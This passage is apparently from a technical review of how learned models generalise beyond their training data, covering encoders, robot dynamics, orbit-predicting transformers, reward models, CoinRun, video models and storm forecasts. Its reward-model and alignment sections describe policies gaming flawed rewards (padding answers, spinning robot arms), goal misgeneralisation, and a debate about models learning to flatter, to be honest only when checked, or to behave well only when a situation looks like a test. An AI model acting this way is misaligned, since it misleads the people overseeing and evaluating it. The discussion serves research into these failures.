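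They conclude that building the required structure into an encoder is generally infeasible. An encoder takes images as input, so the structure it needs depends on the shape of the image manifold in regions where no images are available. A decoder avoids this problem because it takes slots as input, so its designer knows what an unseen combination looks like and can impose the right structure there. They also prove that when an image has at least as many pixel values as the cube of the number of slot values, the correct encoder can have almost any slope and any curvature at a given image, so there is no general pattern for a designer to enforce.

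Brady and colleagues tested this on photorealistic images containing one or two of 32 kinds of animal against one of 10 backgrounds, with some combinations held back from training. Encoder-only models scored about 99.8% on familiar combinations, but most of those trained from scratch or pretrained on smaller image collections did badly on new pairings of animal and background. SigLIP2, an image model pretrained on far more data, did well, and extra labels helped too. On new pairs of animals, all the models scored almost perfectly, probably because the animals never overlapped in the images.

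They then used the decoder in two ways. First, they trained the encoder on the decoder's drawings of mixed slots, as Wiedemer and colleagues had done. Second, they adjusted the slots for each new image until the decoder's drawing matched it. On new pairings of animal and background, the first method raised accuracy significantly without any more data, and adding the second raised it further. Mixing slots couldn't help with new pairings of animal and texture, because the slots held whole animals and backgrounds, but adjusting the slots for each image clearly raised accuracy there too.

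The paper's title is stronger than its results. Large-scale pretraining also worked, although it needed much more data. Brady and colleagues accept that an encoder might happen to learn the right structure in ordinary training. Their proofs cover only one family of images, and the test scenes were simple.

### Constraints learned from a robot's movements

Designers don't always have to supply the structure themselves. Lin, Chou and Berenson (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Learned Dynamics by Learning Pseudometrics and Constraint Manifolds*, extracted it from records of moving robots. A two-wheeled robot can roll forwards and turn, but it can't slide sideways. If θ is its heading and v_x and v_y are its velocities along the two axes of the floor, then

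−v_x sin θ + v_y cos θ = 0

This equation describes a surface, called a constraint manifold, that contains every possible movement. No controller can take an ideal wheeled robot off this surface, whereas the thermostat line exists only because of the thermostat. If the constraint is exactly right and a model predicts a velocity off the surface, moving the prediction to the nearest point on the surface can only reduce the error.

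Lin and colleagues first looked for inputs that didn't affect the robot's motion. They compared moments when the robot moved in the same way from different states, found that its position on the floor had no effect on how it moved, and removed position from the model's inputs. Then they used the model to predict the robot's velocity under many different commands in the same state. A direction missing from all of these predictions is probably one in which the robot can't move. They estimated the constraint from these missing directions and corrected the model's later predictions to satisfy it.

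The table gives the total error over a series of predicted steps in unfamiliar states, without added noise. The ideal constraint is the one the method would find with perfect data or, for the physical robot, the textbook equation above. The series differed in length, so the errors can't be compared between robots.

| Robot | Standard model | Irrelevant inputs removed | With learned constraint | With ideal constraint |
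|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wheeled robot | 9.08 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.51 |
| Physical wheeled robot | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Simulated quadrotor | 87.91 | 66.93 | 64.78 | 23.79 |

Most of the improvement for the wheeled robots came from removing inputs. Removing them is a version of the voxel idea, since it assumes that the robot moves by the same rule everywhere on the floor. The learned constraint added little in these tests, and the quadrotor results varied so much between runs that the small gain there is almost no evidence of a benefit. With noisy measurements, the learned constraint helped the physical robot and the quadrotor more, but it still made almost no difference to the simulated wheeled robot. On the physical robot with moderate noise, removing inputs reduced the error only from 1.68 to 1.58, and the learned constraint brought it down to 0.90.

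These experiments mostly tested extrapolation. The robots' positions and headings varied during training, and the models also received a short record from close to the test region. On data from a submanifold, the method could make predictions worse, because it can't distinguish a law of physics from a regularity that a controller produces. Trained on the thermostat log, it would probably learn that the indoor temperature can't change, and then correct every prediction of a cold house back to 22 °C. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by driving the robots with random commands, which provide the kind of variation that the thermostat removes.

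### Planetary orbits

Planetary orbits can test whether a general-purpose network finds the right structure by itself. Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. For a single planet circling a star, the two accounts predict the same path. Their predictions differ when a passing star disturbs the planet, because the planet leaves its old ellipse but still follows the law of gravity. Records of undisturbed orbits therefore cover only the slice of possible motions on which the two accounts agree. The whole range of motions is simpler than that slice in Ord's sense, since one law replaces a separate ellipse for every planet.

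Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the model the bin numbers as a sequence, like words in a text. On new solar systems, its predictions of the next position had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean that the model accounted for all the variation.

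They then tested whether the model had learned anything like Newton's force. They trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. Next they trained it to output the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. A comparison model that received the true positions, velocities and masses gave the correct law every time.

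The comparison model had an advantage because the transformer had little evidence of a light planet's mass, which barely affects the planet's own orbit. But that can't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance. In a broader test, Vafa and colleagues trained the model on 100 small datasets whose outcomes were simple functions of the true masses, positions and velocities. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states. They contrast this with earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, whose network recovered the law of gravity from orbits. That network had Newton's laws of motion built in, so it only had to find the formula for the force.

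In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that much weaker assumptions are enough. The transformer starts with a random code for each bin, so at first it treats neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, the codes in the model released by Vafa and colleagues gave only a rough map of space, with an R² of about 0.86 between the true coordinates and the best estimates from the codes. That is too rough for calculating distances accurately, let alone their inverse squares. Liu and colleagues therefore began by giving their transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins.

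This caused small errors to build up when the model predicted many steps ahead from its own earlier predictions, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the training inputs made the model better at correcting its errors. With the best amount of noise, it predicted orbits more accurately than the models that used bins, whatever the amount of training data.

The model still didn't represent the force precisely until it was limited to seeing the last two positions. When it could see the last 100, the shape of the ellipse could be read from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With the last two, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The model with the longer memory predicted orbits better, so a developer who chose between the two by held-out error would have picked the one that had learned ellipses.

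This is good evidence that a simple design choice can change what a network learns from the same slice. But the experiment was easier than Vafa and colleagues' because every star pulled equally strongly, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Reading a quantity from a network's internal activity also doesn't prove that the network uses it, as Vafa and colleagues had pointed out. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would work on unfamiliar motion, but their experiments involved only undisturbed orbits.

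Other recent work on orbits leaves the same gap. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), a network trained on simulated orbits without physical labels recovered the relation between a planet's orbital frequency and the size of its orbit, with a fitted exponent of −1.4991 against a true value of −1.5. But this relation is another of Kepler's laws, so it too describes only undisturbed orbits. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) takes a more direct approach and trains a network to output force, energy and angular momentum as well as the next position. The correct values for the force come from Newton's formula, so someone has to know the law already.

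The two-position window used by Liu and colleagues also depends on prior knowledge, though less of it. Two positions give a planet's location and approximate velocity, which are enough to predict its next position if every star pulls equally strongly. If the stars had different masses, the model would need at least a third position to estimate the planet's acceleration, and from that the strength of the pull. More training data could not replace the missing position. The short window helped here because the experiment had no hidden quantity for the model to infer from earlier positions.

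## Reward and preference models trained on narrow comparisons

A reward model scores outcomes by how much people would like them, unlike the models of houses, robots and orbits, which predicted what would happen next. Gaps in its training data matter more than in ordinary prediction, because developers then train a second system to search for high scores, including in directions the comparisons never covered.

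### How comparisons become a score

To train a reward model for a chatbot, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The model r gives each answer a number, and the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, turns two such numbers into the probability of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. A's chance rises to 73% if it leads by 1 point and 95% if it leads by 3. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For a robot, the formula compares two trajectories (records of complete attempts at a task), and r is the sum of the rewards at each step.

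Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a policy, the rule by which the chatbot or robot picks its actions, to earn high scores. The system tries actions, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely.

### Helpfulness and length

*When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) describes a common bias in human raters, who tend to prefer longer answers even when these are less informative. But a reward model can wrongly reward or penalise length even if the raters don't care about it.

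Suppose they judge only helpfulness, h, and that length, l, measured in suitable units, happens to equal h in every training answer. The reward model is

r = w_h h + w_l l

On the training answers this equals (w_h + w_l) h. The comparisons fix the sum of the weights at 1 but not the individual weights, as in the regression on a line. Because the two inputs are identical in every training answer, gradient descent from zero changes both weights equally at every step and ends with r = (h + l)/2. No model could predict the raters' choices better on the training answers or on held-out answers like them.

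Now a chatbot trains against this score. It can use up to 10 units of effort per answer. A unit of helpfulness takes 1 unit of effort, and a unit of length takes only 0.1, because padding is easy.

| Answer | h | l | Learned score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer with h = l, as in training | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| All effort on helpfulness | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| All effort on length | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

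Training pushes the chatbot towards the worthless output in the last row, even though the raters made no mistakes and the reward model passed every test its data allowed.

Pure padding outscores pure helpfulness whenever w_l is above 1/11, or about 0.09, so the result doesn't depend on the even split. With a weight of 0.1 on length and 0.9 on helpfulness, pure padding still scores 10 and pure helpfulness 9. A small error in a weight is enough to cause this if the quantity it multiplies is easy to increase.

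### When a low average error is enough

Some simple arithmetic shows when a low average error does protect against this. Let D(x) be the share of the training data at outcome x, and let ε be the reward model's average error over the data. The error at any single outcome can't exceed ε / D(x), since otherwise that outcome alone would push the average above ε. If every outcome has a share of at least p, the outcome with the highest learned score is worse than the truly best one by at most

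2ε / p

because the model can overrate the first by ε / p and underrate the second by the same amount.

Suppose true values run from 0 to 1. If the rarest outcome makes up 1% of the data, an average error of 0.0005 limits the loss to 0.1. If the rarest outcome is one in a million, the same limit requires an average error of 0.00000005. For any fixed error above zero, some bad outcome could be so rare in the data that the model gives it the top score without exceeding that error. There are so many possible chatbot answers that almost all of them are missing from any dataset, so the guarantee doesn't cover them unless the model's assumptions carry over from the answers it was trained on.

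Developers therefore add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original language model. For a penalty of strength β, as Zhu and colleagues set out, the best policy produces each answer y with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β)

where π_ref(y) is the original model's probability of producing y. Suppose the original model produces the all-padding answer a billion times less often than the best answer of the training kind. The padding leads by 41 points. With β = 1, it becomes more than 500 million times as likely as the good answer. With β = 10, it remains about 17 million times less likely. The stronger penalty also slows real improvement, because an extra point of score then makes an answer only 11% more likely.

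### Robots that scored well and failed

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that reward models for simulated robots failed in much the same way as the one in the length example. The three tasks were moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. A known formula defined the true reward for each task and decided every comparison, so human error played no part in the main test. The trajectories came from a competent controller with varying amounts of random disturbance. For each task, the researchers trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

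| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the good one (45.0 versus 3.4 on the first task), so weak reinforcement learning can't explain the failures.

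The arm folded up and spun instead of moving to the target. In the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning raised the speed far beyond anything in the comparisons and so scored highly, as padding did in the length example. In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance, so it gave even higher scores when the spoon continued past the mouth and behind the head.

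Each reward model had 52,326 comparisons, exactly the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form, so the comparisons probably covered only a few hundred attempts at each task.

Tien and colleagues tested several remedies. Removing joint angles and speeds from the inputs helped the arm a great deal but did not help with feeding, because there the reward model needed the misleading input. For scratching, larger datasets and networks failed, but adding an input indicating whether the robot had scratched the itch raised performance sharply. A penalty for leaving the training data made matters worse in their test, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too.

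They also made the simulated raters choose with some randomness. The resulting reward models were closer to the true reward on the training states than models trained on perfect choices, but further from it on the states that the policies went on to visit.

These were small networks on simple tasks, and later work moved to language models. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this failure reward confusion and treats it as causal confusion that arises while a model learns a reward.

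### The coin at the end of the level

A correct reward doesn't remove the problem, because the policy also learns from limited data. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

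The agent picked up some coins by accident, and a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), measured how often this happens. A standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the displaced coin in 59.13% of test levels. An agent that ignored the coin would have got it in 55.50%, and the paper suggests that skill at avoiding hazards could explain the difference. The paper also presents a method meant to find the right goal by continuing to learn on the new levels without rewards.

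Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and raising the share reduced them further. Shah, Varma and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), instead varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level. Their agent then collected coins anywhere, including far outside that range.

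A little variation didn't always work so well. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that the corner remained a fairly good guess in every maze, whereas running to the end in CoinRun could be useless when the coin was placed at random.

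Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a theory that may explain why a small share of exceptions can matter so much. It concerns Bayesian inference, which weighs every possible setting of a network by how well it explains the data. Suppose a simple rule has an average error higher by Δℓ than a complex one, and the complex rule exceeds it by Δλ on the theory's measure of complexity. For n examples, the simple rule is favoured roughly as long as

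n Δℓ < Δλ ln n

If the coin never moves, both rules fit perfectly, so Δℓ is zero and the theory favours the simple rule however large n becomes. If the coin moves in a few levels, Δℓ is positive and the theory favours the complex rule once there is enough data. With Δℓ = 0.01 and Δλ = 10, the preference switches at about 9,100 examples. Gradient descent doesn't follow this theory exactly, and we can't use it to predict whether "go right" is the simpler rule for a given network.

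Two parts of a single CoinRun agent learned different rules. The agent had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far.

### Coverage in preference data

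In real comparisons, two qualities often coincide almost as closely as the coin and the end of the level, though seldom perfectly. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) study how much this matters. Taken literally, positivity would require every possible pair of answers to have a chance of appearing in the data. This is unrealistic for text, so they weaken the requirement by assuming that a limited set of features, such as accuracy, tone and completeness, determines how people rate an answer. A reward model can then judge new texts if the data cover every combination of features, but some combinations are scarce, such as answers that are both complete and short.

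They tested this on UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot answers scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and built training sets that varied in how strongly the two scores were correlated. The reward models saw only the texts and the resulting choices. One test used new examples with the same correlation as in training, and another used examples in which truthful answers tended to follow instructions badly.

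| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy falls by less than 2 points on familiar data and by almost 7 on the reversed data. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary practice. Correlation in training doesn't explain all of the loss on the reversed data, because even the model in the first row lost nearly 5 points there.

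The people who write the prompts can narrow the data further. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialised questions than other users and are also more likely to enjoy technical answers. Expertise is then a confounder, and a reward model may learn to favour jargon in answers to specialised questions, whoever asks them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a similar problem with data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, each group on its own kind of prompt. They gave the reward model each rater's aim as an input. When aim and type of prompt always went together in training, every design they tried scored below 55% on the opposite pairings, little better than guessing. All of them did better when the training data mixed the pairings. A design that kept its description of the text separate from the rater's aim did better than a simple one, and its advantage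 was largest when the correlation was strong but incomplete.

They conclude that changes to the architecture have inherent limits and that developers should collect comparisons that deliberately vary one feature at a time. In the length example, this would take little data. Suppose raters compare two equally helpful answers that differ by one unit of length, and choose at random because they don't care about length. After N such comparisons, the standard error of w_l is 2/√N, so about 1,900 comparisons would bring two standard errors down to the danger threshold of 0.09. If the answers differed by ten units, about 20 would be enough. The calculation assumes that the effect of length is linear, and the developer must already suspect that length is a problem.

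Expert comparisons are often too expensive to collect in large numbers. Zhu and colleagues prove that plentiful judgements from less expert people can reduce the number of expert judgements needed, under three conditions. Both groups must treat the same prompts as equivalent, the less expert group must be capable of giving every answer an expert would give, and a small change in its answers must correspond to a limited change in the expert's. The model can then learn how to group prompts from the less expert judgements, and needs expert judgements only to correct its answer for each group. They think student doctors might meet these conditions as stand-ins for experienced ones, but that anonymous crowd workers would not.

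### Recent tests on unfamiliar data

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that reward models still lose accuracy when styles or tasks change, though the loss varies widely. Accuracy usually means the share of unseen comparisons that the model ranks correctly, with ties counting as half, as in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025).

*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to what a user asks for. It uses sets of four answers in different styles, with a prompt written by a language model to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to a workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ranked the four answers in the same order whatever the prompt would get half the comparisons right. Three open reward models in the Skywork series, each with about 8 billion parameters,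 scored between 65% and 70%. They evidently took some account of the request, but ranked the wrong style higher in about a third of comparisons.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy was 72.3% on familiar data and 70.29% when the prompts were in other languages. Accuracy fell to 65.69% when some words in the answers were replaced with random ones. That drop is hard to interpret because the random words may also have made it less clear which answer was better. The survey also covers implicit reward models, which have no separate scoring network and derive an answer's score from the probability a language model gives it. These lost up to 7% when a different language model had written the answers, and did worse than ordinary reward models.

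Variation in the training data seems to matter for robots too. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a model that scores camera images of a robot against a written goal. Its training data included many wordings of each goal, and new wordings lowered its accuracy by only 0.002. Judging a new task, such as closing a drawer after training only on opening one, was much harder.

These accuracy figures don't measure what happens when a policy is optimised for high scores. Tien and colleagues' reward models ranked more than 92% of comparisons correctly, but the policies trained on them still failed. A policy can exploit the same reward error every time it acts, but accuracy counts each comparison only once, however large the error.

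### Would broader training make AI systems behave well?

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues observe that most current alignment methods work by shaping the training data, so the data's coverage matters here too. A chatbot is trained mainly on small tasks, but its developers also want it to behave well when the stakes are far higher.

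*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a 2026 forum post, proposes adding situations to the training data such as a user arguing that the model should help copy itself out of its developer's control, or a persuasive argument that the model's real goal differs from its instructions. Each kind of decision would appear in many contexts and at many lengths, so that the model learns to disregard context and length. Most of the training would stay the same. The author expects this to help but not to solve alignment on its own. In CoinRun, changing 2% of levels made a large difference, which is encouraging for the plan, but the researchers knew exactly which quantity to vary.

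One commenter asked what the relevant dimensions are for language, which has no obvious equivalent of a coin's position. The space of possible texts is so large that covering even slightly more of it could take many times more data. The author replied that nobody knows, but that models appear to represent abstract qualities such as honesty. They added that training for honesty might instead teach something narrower, such as being honest only when someone can tell. If trainers can check every example they reward, the two qualities appear together throughout training, as helpfulness and length did.

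Another commenter said that the AI company Anthropic had already tried something similar with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become better at recognising tests. The author accepted this and said the attempt seemed to have backfired. The exchange is second-hand and contains no measurements, but the problem is plausible. Unusual, high-stakes scenarios can look artificial, so a model might learn to behave well only when a situation looks like a test. More examples of the same artificial kind would fit both that rule and the intended one. The author suggested more varied contexts but was unsure how much they would help.

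A third objection was that anyone with a process for generating good decisions in every new situation could use that process directly. The author answered that a model trained on those decisions would be faster and would depend less on a written prompt, which a capable system might disregard.

Some alignment researchers doubt that broader data would be enough, because they expect good behaviour to generalise less readily than competence. Almost any task rewards accurate reasoning, even if it is badly designed, whereas only deliberate human feedback rewards human values. Errors in competence also tend to be easier to detect. A model that miscalculates the load on a bridge can find the error when its simulation fails, but a model that has learned to flatter people gets no such signal, and if it examines its flattery, it uses the values it already has. If raters also reward agreeable answers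 over sincere ones, flattery earns the best score in training, and broader examples with the same flaw would only reinforce it.

Critics reply that language models already learn a great deal about human values from text, so training may only have to connect that knowledge to behaviour. Those who expect poor generalisation answer that making this connection is the hard part, because a model can represent what people want without acting on it. Critics also say that anyone who assumed failure on unfamiliar cases would have predicted that neural networks don't work at all, and that researchers should measure generalisation instead.

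Both sides argue about evolution. It selected humans for having descendants, yet humans invented contraception, which looks like a case of abilities persisting after the original goal stopped guiding behaviour. An older forum debate, *Will Capabilities Generalise More?*, includes two objections to this comparison. The first is that evolution may be a very weak optimiser compared with modern training. The second is that what a person learns in a lifetime is a better comparison, since human brains are reinforcement learners.

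CoinRun's training levels varied the obstacles in thousands of ways but never the coin's position. This alone could explain why the agent could still get past obstacles but failed to pursue the coin when it was moved, so the result may support the pessimists less than it first seems to.

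## World models tested outside the states they were trained on

Moving the coin in CoinRun exposed the agent's real goal because the researchers knew what a good agent would have done. Researchers can test world models in a similar way and measure the error exactly. They remove some states from the training data, train the model on the rest, and compare its predictions for the missing states with a simulator or the historical record. They have done this for video, simple mechanical systems, storms and the climate, and the models predicted some kinds of missing state much more accurately than others.

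### Colliding balls on video

Some developers hope that a network trained to continue videos will learn the laws of physics and become a general world model. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulated videos of flat shapes that obeyed the laws of mechanics exactly. In each video, a ball moved at constant speed, two balls collided, or a ball fell in a curve. The model was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a video. It received the first three frames, which are enough to work out how fast each ball is moving, and generated the rest. The researchers measured the balls' velocities in the generated video and calculated their average difference from the true velocities.

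For a single ball at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million videos had an error of 0.012 within the range of sizes and speeds in its training data and 0.427 outside it, about 35 times as large. Even a perfect video would have scored 0.010, because the measurement is slightly inaccurate. More data made no consistent difference outside the range. A smaller model's error there was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. Increasing the model's size to 456 million parameters didn't reduce the error outside the range.

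When the training videos showed only fast balls, the model tended to make slow balls speed up. When the training data also included mirror images of those videos, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model imitates similar training videos instead of applying a general rule.

In another test, the training videos showed red balls and blue squares but no blue balls or red squares, so a blue ball was off-manifold. When the opening frames showed a blue ball, the model immediately turned it into a blue square. It changed the shape to match the colour in all 1,400 test cases. Nothing in the training data favoured keeping colour over shape, so this preference must have come from the model's inductive bias. In similar tests, the model also prioritised size over velocity, and velocity over shape.

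Kang and colleagues removed square patches from the range of starting speeds in the model's training videos of two colliding balls. Inside patches surrounded by training data, the model's errors were about as small as on familiar speeds, but they were large outside the convex hull of the training data. When one ball's training speeds left a wide gap, running only from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4, the model shifted speeds in between towards one group or the other. Putting some of the missing speeds back improved the predictions, even though the total number of videos stayed the same.

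To test new combinations, the researchers used more complicated scenes in which a red ball and four other objects fell and collided. They chose the four objects from eight types, which gives 70 possible combinations, and kept 10 for testing. People then judged whether each generated video looked physically plausible.

| Model size | Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
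|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million parameters | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million parameters | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million parameters | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million parameters | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Each combination added 100,000 videos, so the more varied training sets were also larger. Variety is still the more likely cause of the improvement, because the smallest set already had 600,000 videos and the model trained on it did well on familiar combinations.

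The smallest set also contained every kind of two-object interaction among the eight object types. A model that had learned how each pair interacts and applied this in every scene should have handled most of the new combinations. The voxel proposal builds in this kind of reuse, but the video model evidently hadn't learned it from six combinations. It did succeed in some simpler cases, such as showing a square moving while a ball bounced off a wall after training on videos of each alone.

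Tests of newer video models are harder to interpret because outsiders rarely know exactly what the training footage contained. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) reports that even the best models frequently break physical laws. In *Apple-π* (2026), a set of physics tests for video models, scores were generally lower when several laws applied in sequence than when only one applied. In a sequence, the model has to carry an object's position and speed from one stage to the next. Scores were also lower on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws. *PhysRVG* (2026) gives more encouraging examples of a video model, trained by reinforcement learning on simple pendulums and collisions, producing convincing motion in unfamiliar scenes. However, these examples were selected and don't provide an error rate.

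Some of these failures may occur even though the network contains the relevant information. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that the internal activity of video diffusion models indicates whether a motion is physically plausible, even when the models generate video that breaks the physical law involved. Better generation methods might therefore make use of this information.

### Basins of attraction

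A marble released in a landscape with two valleys comes to rest at the bottom of one of them. Each resting place is an attractor, a state or repeating cycle that a system settles into. The starting points that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction. A marble that starts in one basin never enters the other without a push from outside. Records of marbles released in the first valley therefore contain no observations of the second, no matter how long the records are.

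A one-variable system shows why this matters:

dx/dt = x − x³

In the system dx/dt = x − x³, x moves towards 1 from any positive start and towards −1 from any negative start. Suppose all the data come from positive values. Another system might follow the same equation for positive x but dx/dt = x − x³/4 for negative x. It would fit all the data perfectly, and its two pieces would meet at zero without a jump or kink, but from a negative start it would settle at −2. Replacing the 4 with another positive number moves the negative attractor, so infinitely many systems fit the data.

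In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result. If a model class is flexible enough to represent any smooth system, it contains infinitely many models that are exactly right in the observed basins and substantially wrong elsewhere. They also prove that when a model misses an attractor, its error over the whole state space is proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin.

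A modeller can avoid this problem if they know which terms the equation might contain. If dx/dt is some combination of 1, x, x² and x³, its values at four different positive points determine all four coefficients, and so also the attractor at −1. SINDy works this way, choosing a few terms from a list the modeller supplies. Göring and colleagues prove that a single trajectory from one basin can be enough to determine the dynamics in all the others, if the list contains the right terms and the trajectory doesn't satisfy an equation made from them.

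The second condition rules out a form of the submanifold problem. If a system with two variables stays on the circle x² + y² = 1, then x² + y² − 1 is zero throughout the record, and the modeller can add any multiple of it to the equations without affecting the fit. In a demonstration with a two-cycle system, SINDy recovered the equations from the inner cycle but not from the outer one, where the variables satisfied a constraint of this kind.

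Leaving out a necessary term can be just as damaging. Without x³ in the list, a modeller might fit 1.5x − 1.5x² to the one-variable system. This is off by at most 0.05 between 0 and 1, but it sends every negative x towards minus infinity. Nobody has a complete list of terms for a brain or the climate, and using a very long list doesn't solve the problem, because too many combinations of terms then fit the data.

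Göring and colleagues tested three common types of flexible model on the Duffing oscillator, a system with two basins of attraction. They trained each type 50 times on four trajectories from one basin. The models reproduced the dynamics in that basin but generally failed in the other. Training on more data from the first basin didn't fix this, but training on data from both basins quickly did.

The networks could represent both basins. The researchers took 20 networks that already handled both and continued training them on only one. Error in the other basin rose about 20-fold, while error in the first barely changed. Removing the second basin's data let the weights move in more directions without increasing the training error, and training moved them away from the correct solution. The usual starting weights also favour networks with a single resting state, so a preference for simplicity,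 which helps in Ord's ripple example, favours the wrong answer here.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather models learn from far more varied data, but the strongest storms are rare. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed such storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is absent from the historical record.

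The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for 1979 to 2015. Stronger tropical cyclones generally have lower pressure at the centre, so the researchers removed every moment at which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the standard scale. For a control model, they removed the same amount of data but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

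The control model and one trained on all the data forecast these storms fairly well, though both made them somewhat too weak. The model trained without strong storms predicted their tracks about as well as the full model but failed to predict their intensity. Its forecasts followed the strengthening for about a day, but then the predicted strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than anything in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

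The usual scores did not show any of this, because all three versions were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. A forecaster using the version trained without strong storms would have expected a moderate hurricane and had no warning that the forecast was unreliable.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions on data that lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin. These forecast Category 5 storms in that basin much better than the version trained without any strong storms. For 3 of 13 storms in the western Pacific, the version trained without strong Pacific storms did about as well as the full model. The network evidently reused some of what it had learned in other basins, even though its inputs implicitly encode location and it could have learned separate rules for each.

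This reuse did not close the whole gap. The researchers suggest the rest could be due to having fewer strong storms to learn from. That is plausible for the western Pacific, which supplied about 51% of the removed data, but less so for the North Atlantic, which supplied about 9%.

The training data without strong tropical storms still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. These didn't help, probably because they draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses and their winds are less closely related to central pressure. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing water. So the results support reusing patterns between places with the same physics, as the voxel proposal would. But the centre of a Category 5 cyclone contains conditions that weaker cyclones don't, so even a local rule would have had gaps in its training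 data.

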